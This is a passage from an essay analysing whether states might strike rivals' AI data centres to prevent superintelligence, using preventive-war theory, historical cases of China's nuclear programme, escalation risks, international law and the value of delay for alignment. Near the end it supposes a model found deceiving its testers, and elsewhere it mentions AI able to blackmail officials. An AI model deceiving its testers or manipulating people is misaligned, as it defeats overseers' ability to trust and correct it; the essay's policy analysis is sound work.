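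This is close to the opposite of MAIM, whose supporters want data centres to stay vulnerable. The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no country would suddenly become able to dominate the others. If he is right, an attack is never worth the risk. But if AI research accelerates suddenly, protected data centres would let the leader pull away while its rivals could do little to stop it. Mazarr accepts that governments might behave dangerously if they merely believed this was about to happen.

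A leading state could reduce that fear by limiting what it can do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways for the United States to reassure rivals that might otherwise start a preventive war. One way is to send costly signals, which are steps that a government planning to dominate others would be unwilling to take. For example, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave. Delaney considers a similar idea, a rule that American AI must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict rule, or that any promise would bind it once it was dominant.

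American officials have mostly sent the opposite signal. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the New York Times reported in September 2026. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they worry that American talk of winning could provoke it into starting.

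## Retaliation, escalation and the use of the time gained

A government may attack even when it knows that doing so would gain it only a year or two and could start a war, if it thinks waiting would be worse. Political scientists study this reasoning in the theory of preventive war, and their work shows what a government would have to believe for bombing a rival's data centres to seem sensible.

### When waiting looks worse than fighting

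War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. They may hide their true strength or resolve to bargain harder, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement.

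Preventive war comes from the second problem, the inability to commit. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state that would like to accept that promise. Both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. In an AI race, the rising state is whichever one is about to reach superintelligence first, even if it is already the stronger.

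Suppose the two states are in dispute over something worth 1 to each of them. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁, but only with probability p₂ once its rival has superintelligence. War would cost the declining state c_D and the rising state c_R. By attacking now, the declining state can expect p₁ − c_D. If it waits, the most it can hope to get in a settlement is p₂ + c_R, because a rival that had to give up more would do better to fight. Attacking is therefore the better choice when

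p₁ − p₂ > c_D + c_R,

which means that the coming loss of power is greater than the cost of the war to both sides together. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 20%, and war would cost each side 0.15, attacking is worth 0.45 and waiting at most 0.35. If war would cost each side 0.25, the two figures change places and the declining state does better to wait.

A rising state could also make concessions while it is still weak, and if its rise is slow these may be enough to keep the peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore stresses shifts in power that are both large and rapid, which he finds behind pre-emptive as well as preventive wars. For pre-emption, Fearon gives an inequality of the same form, in which p₁ and p₂ are a state's chances of winning if it strikes first or second. He compares the two states to gunslingers. Each would rather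 live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the one who is shot can't punish the other.

The same reasoning can apply to the winner of an AI race. Karl Mueller of RAND, citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a state that already had AGI might attack to keep its lead, because it would then expect to decline as others caught up.

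Between nuclear powers, the damage a war would do is usually enough to rule out an attack. If war would do each side damage worth half of what they are fighting over, the total is 1, and no loss of power can exceed that. An attacker would have to believe that the war would probably stay small. Suppose a conventional war would do each side damage of 0.05, and a nuclear war would do each side damage worth three times the value of what is in dispute. A 5% risk of nuclear war then adds 0.15 to each side's expected damage, which brings the total to 0.40 and exactly offsets the 40-point loss of power in the example. At a 2% risk the total is 0.22 and attacking looks rational, but at 10% it is 0.70 and attacking looks irrational. The decision therefore depends on differences of a few percentage points in a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

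*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons for war to superintelligence and concludes that they create a significant risk of war shortly before one state gets it, mostly because of the commitment problem. That conclusion depends on how much power states expect superintelligence to bring and whether they think an attack could stop a rival from getting it.

### Doubts about the danger and about the attack

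The inequality treats both as certain. Let q be the chance that the rival's AI really would shift the balance of power, and s the chance that an attack would prevent it. As a rough approximation, an attack then makes sense only if

q × s × (p₁ − p₂) > c_D + c_R.

If q and s are both 50%, preventing a 40-point loss is worth only 10 points, far less than the 30 points lost through war in the first example. Even a government certain of the danger would need a 75% chance of success to break even. An attack that only delays the rival is worth even less.

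Fearon himself thinks the shift would be much smaller than many people fear. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a nuclear power or block its warheads. A disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right at once, and the attacker could never rehearse it at full scale. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find ways to deliver warheads without missiles. Great wealth would not help the attacker much. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon says he doesn't know what a state could do about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail people in the state's chain of command.

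Delaney adds that even if a dominant United States were certain of victory, it might leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own growth, reduce its trade and put some American cities at risk.

But Mueller points out that leaders' expectations of AI matter more for stability than its real abilities. An unlikely but extreme forecast may be especially dangerous. In the inequality, a 10% chance of losing 80 points counts the same as an 80% chance of losing 10, but *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds that when states can borrow, the less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. Forecasts about superintelligence are often of this kind, since many experts doubt that it is close while others think it would be decisive.

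Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. The threat of a preventive war deters investment that rivals can see, and peace prevails. But a state that can hide its investment may be tempted to arm in secret and present its new power as an accomplished fact. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming at all, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. The better an attack is likely to work, the more tempting it is on thin evidence. Doubts that strikes on data centres would achieve anything therefore partly protect a country that isn't racing.

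AI does not fit neatly into either case. In the model of Debs and Monteiro, a state has no reason to arm if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k,

where w(1) and w(0) are what it could expect from a war with and without the new weapons, δ is the weight it gives to the future, and k is the cost of arming. Companies build most AI data centres to make money, so the extra cost to a government may be close to zero. A rival can count the data centres and still be as uncertain about military intentions as if the state had hidden them.

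Better information can also make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and fought once it was confident that it could not satisfy him. Similarly, a state might be more likely to attack if a spy confirmed that its rival was months from superintelligence.

*Hedging for Better Bets* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, the declining state contains its rival by limited means short of war. This makes faking cooperation less worthwhile for a hostile rival, so the declining state can trust the cooperation it sees and has no reason to start a preventive war, even if the shift in power is large. Export controls are one such measure, but in AI the leader has been better placed to use them than the country that is behind.

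Powell says a state may also fight because keeping up a defence indefinitely could cost more than removing the threat once. An AI race is expensive enough for this to tempt a government. But a strike on data centres would not remove the threat, so the attacker would have to pay for the war and still keep funding the race.

### Two attacks that did not happen

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy, and his officials studied air strikes and sabotage. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme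 or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance in Asia enough to justify the political damage and military risk of an attack. He also thought an attack would at best delay China's programme, and might miss plants that American intelligence had not found. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, though they kept the option open in case war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb a month later.

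China's first nuclear test showed that the planner had been right about the intelligence. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had identified at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they had believed was not yet working. A raid on the suspected reactor alone would have risked a war without affecting the first bomb.

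The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons but few means of delivering them. In March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri river, and the fighting continued into the summer. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if his country attacked China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made it known that it would be deeply concerned. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

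The Soviet Union's reasons for holding back are less certain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister wanted a massive nuclear attack on China, while others feared an endless war with such an enormous country. He added that the Soviet embassy in Washington had warned that the United States would not stay passive. But his account is largely second-hand. Moscow may also have been bluffing to make China negotiate, in which case the threat achieved its immediate aim.

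Moscow got its talks with China, but not much more. China feared the talks were a cover for an attack and put its armed forces on high alert. The two countries did not agree on most of their eastern border until 1991. Fear of the Soviet Union also pushed China towards the United States, helping to persuade Mao to receive President Nixon in 1972.

### How a strike could widen into war

An American strike on Chinese data centres would hit targets deep inside China, and the Chinese government would have only minutes to judge whether its nuclear forces were next. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 600 nuclear warheads. China has promised never to use them first, but nobody knows whether it would keep that promise after an attack on its mainland. A Chinese missile strike on the United States might be even easier to misread. As far as the public knows, China's intercontinental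 missiles carry only nuclear warheads, so Washington would probably assume that any fired at the United States were nuclear until they landed.

Data centres that serve both companies and armed forces add to the danger. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls combining commercial and military work at one site a liability, as Iran's stated reason for striking Amazon in Bahrain illustrates. An attacker that meant only to stop a training run might also cut off systems the victim uses to plan operations or track enemy movements. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has warned of a similar problem with satellites and communications systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that loses them in a conventional attack may think its enemy is preparing a nuclear one.

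China might respond to a strike on its data centres by attacking or blockading Taiwan, which would cut off most American supplies of new AI chips and could bring in American forces. If a war over Taiwan came first, Mueller expects that either side might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or gain leverage, whether or not superintelligence was close.

Retaliation in kind suits the side that is losing the race, though it may seem like a way to keep the conflict limited. If each country destroys 90% of the other's compute, the ratio between them stays the same, but both have further to go, and the one that was about to lose has gained time. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than an equal response, such as attacks on ports, military bases or the wider economy. Such threats are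 less believable and more dangerous to carry out.

Each side would also know that the other was considering all this. If both thought striking first gave a large advantage, Fearon's gunslinger problem would apply to their armed forces as well as to their AI projects.

### Why the victim might hold back

Some attacks on a country's territory have led to restrained responses. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave advance warning of its retaliation and fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within a day or so. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did not retaliate with force after Israel bombed their reactors. However, none of these countries could have won a war with its attacker, and Iran's restraint did not prevent the much larger war of 2026. India and Pakistan are a better comparison because both have nuclear weapons. In May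 2025 they attacked each other's air bases and agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting, but neither was trying to stop the other from gaining lasting dominance.

The attacker could make restraint easier by starting small, with a cyberattack or one damaged building. Delaney suggests that Washington could attribute a slowdown to its own safety concerns, to avoid appearing to submit to China. Hawks might still see any concession after an attack as weakness.

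Unequal stakes could have the same effect. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even with the weaker army. If China attacked because it feared for its survival, while the United States was fighting only for a lead in technology, Washington might back down first.

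This argument is plausible before an attack but much weaker afterwards. Once missiles have hit American soil, the United States is also fighting for its own security and its reputation for answering attacks. A small first step partly avoids this problem but gains very little time.

### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and a state can defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also use force to stop an imminent attack if nothing else would. Few accept force against a danger that is still developing. As Mueller puts it in Kreps and colleagues, a pre-emptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually isn't.

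The closest ruling concerns Israel's raid on Osirak, which Israel claimed was self-defence. In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June 1981, the Security Council strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for the resolution after making sure that it contained no sanctions. The Council passed no such resolution after Israel's 2007 raid on Syria. Governments have become more tolerant of such attacks in practice, but the legal rule has not clearly changed.

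A government that bombed a data centre to prevent superintelligence would have a weaker legal case than Israel had. A nuclear bomb is a weapon, whereas most uses of AI are peaceful, and a training run would not by itself be evidence that an attack was imminent. The UN Security Council could authorise a strike on a small country, but the United States and China could each veto a strike on their own territory. A treaty against superintelligence would help only partly, because the UN Charter takes precedence over other agreements. Lawyers would probably dispute whether the treaty's members could consent in advance to being bombed, and countries that had not signed would not have consented.

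Different rules apply to what an army may attack once a war has begun. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. China has joined this agreement, and the United States, which has not, accepts a similar definition but reads it more broadly to include some industries that sustain a war effort.

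A data centre that helps an army choose targets becomes a lawful target, even if a private company owns it and most of its customers are civilians. The attacker still has to take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the site also runs a hospital's systems, the harm considered should include foreseeable harm to patients from losing them. A data centre that serves only banks and shops is normally protected.

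A site used to train a commercial model is a harder case. The word "purpose" covers intended future use, so the site might qualify as a military objective if the developer was preparing the model for the armed forces. The mere possibility that a better model will one day be useful in war would probably not be enough, because the advantage from destroying the site would be too speculative to count as definite. The broader American reading would make such attacks easier to justify, including attacks on American data centres. But a state that had no right to start the war cannot lawfully attack even a purely military AI laboratory.

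### What the time would be worth

Delaney compares a world in which attacks force a joint slowdown, one in which they lead to nuclear war, and one in which the United States races ahead undisturbed. Much depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A simple version of the comparison leaves out which country ends up in charge. Let a be the chance that people keep control of superintelligence without a delay, b the chance with one, and w the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If nuclear war and loss of control are equally bad, attacking improves the odds only when

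b × (1 − w) > a.

If an attack carries a 10% risk of nuclear war, someone who thinks the chance of keeping control of AI is 50% would need the delay to raise it above 56% to justify the attack. Someone who starts at 10% would need only a little over 11%, while for someone who starts at 90% no delay could be worth the risk. This helps explain why Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, accepts a risk of war that most people would not.

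The disagreement is then about how much a delay would raise the chance of keeping control. Even a few months could be valuable at the right moment. A developer that has found its model deceiving its testers, for example, might need only that long to discover why. But safety researchers also need chips, and an attack would destroy theirs too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another argument, made by supporters of racing, that alignment research advances mainly by studying the most capable models and using them as researchers. If so, stopping those models would also slow safety work. That objection is weaker when the developer already has a dangerous model that nobody has had time to examine.

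Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the value of delay in general. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other. If she is right, an attack would prolong the danger by delaying AGI. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. On his view, a delay would help only if the competition eased, and bombing one of the competitors is unlikely to ease it.

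According to the paper that presents a computer model of strikes on the United States and China, time gained by force is of low quality. The victim would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military control and concentrate on abilities that could defeat the attacker. If the programme became as secretive as Iraq's nuclear programme did after Osirak, its researchers would have less freedom to publish a safety problem or ask outsiders for help. If the victim still reached superintelligence first, it would also have less reason to treat the attacker generously.

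Attacks would also make bargaining harder. An agreement signed under bombardment has its own commitment problem, because the victim has every reason to break the agreement once it is strong enough. The attacker would need thorough inspections to prevent that, but inspectors have not returned to the bombed enrichment sites in Iran.

A frightening crisis can also lead to agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But neither had bombed the other's territory, and both had been frightened by the same danger. An attack on an AI programme might lead to a settlement if both governments came to fear superintelligence as well as each other.

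The attacker could encourage the victim to spend the delay on safety by stopping its own large training runs on the day of the attack, opening its data centres to inspectors and proposing the same limits for both sides. If the attacker went on training instead, the victim would conclude that the attack had been an attempt to win the race, and would have little reason to use the time that way.
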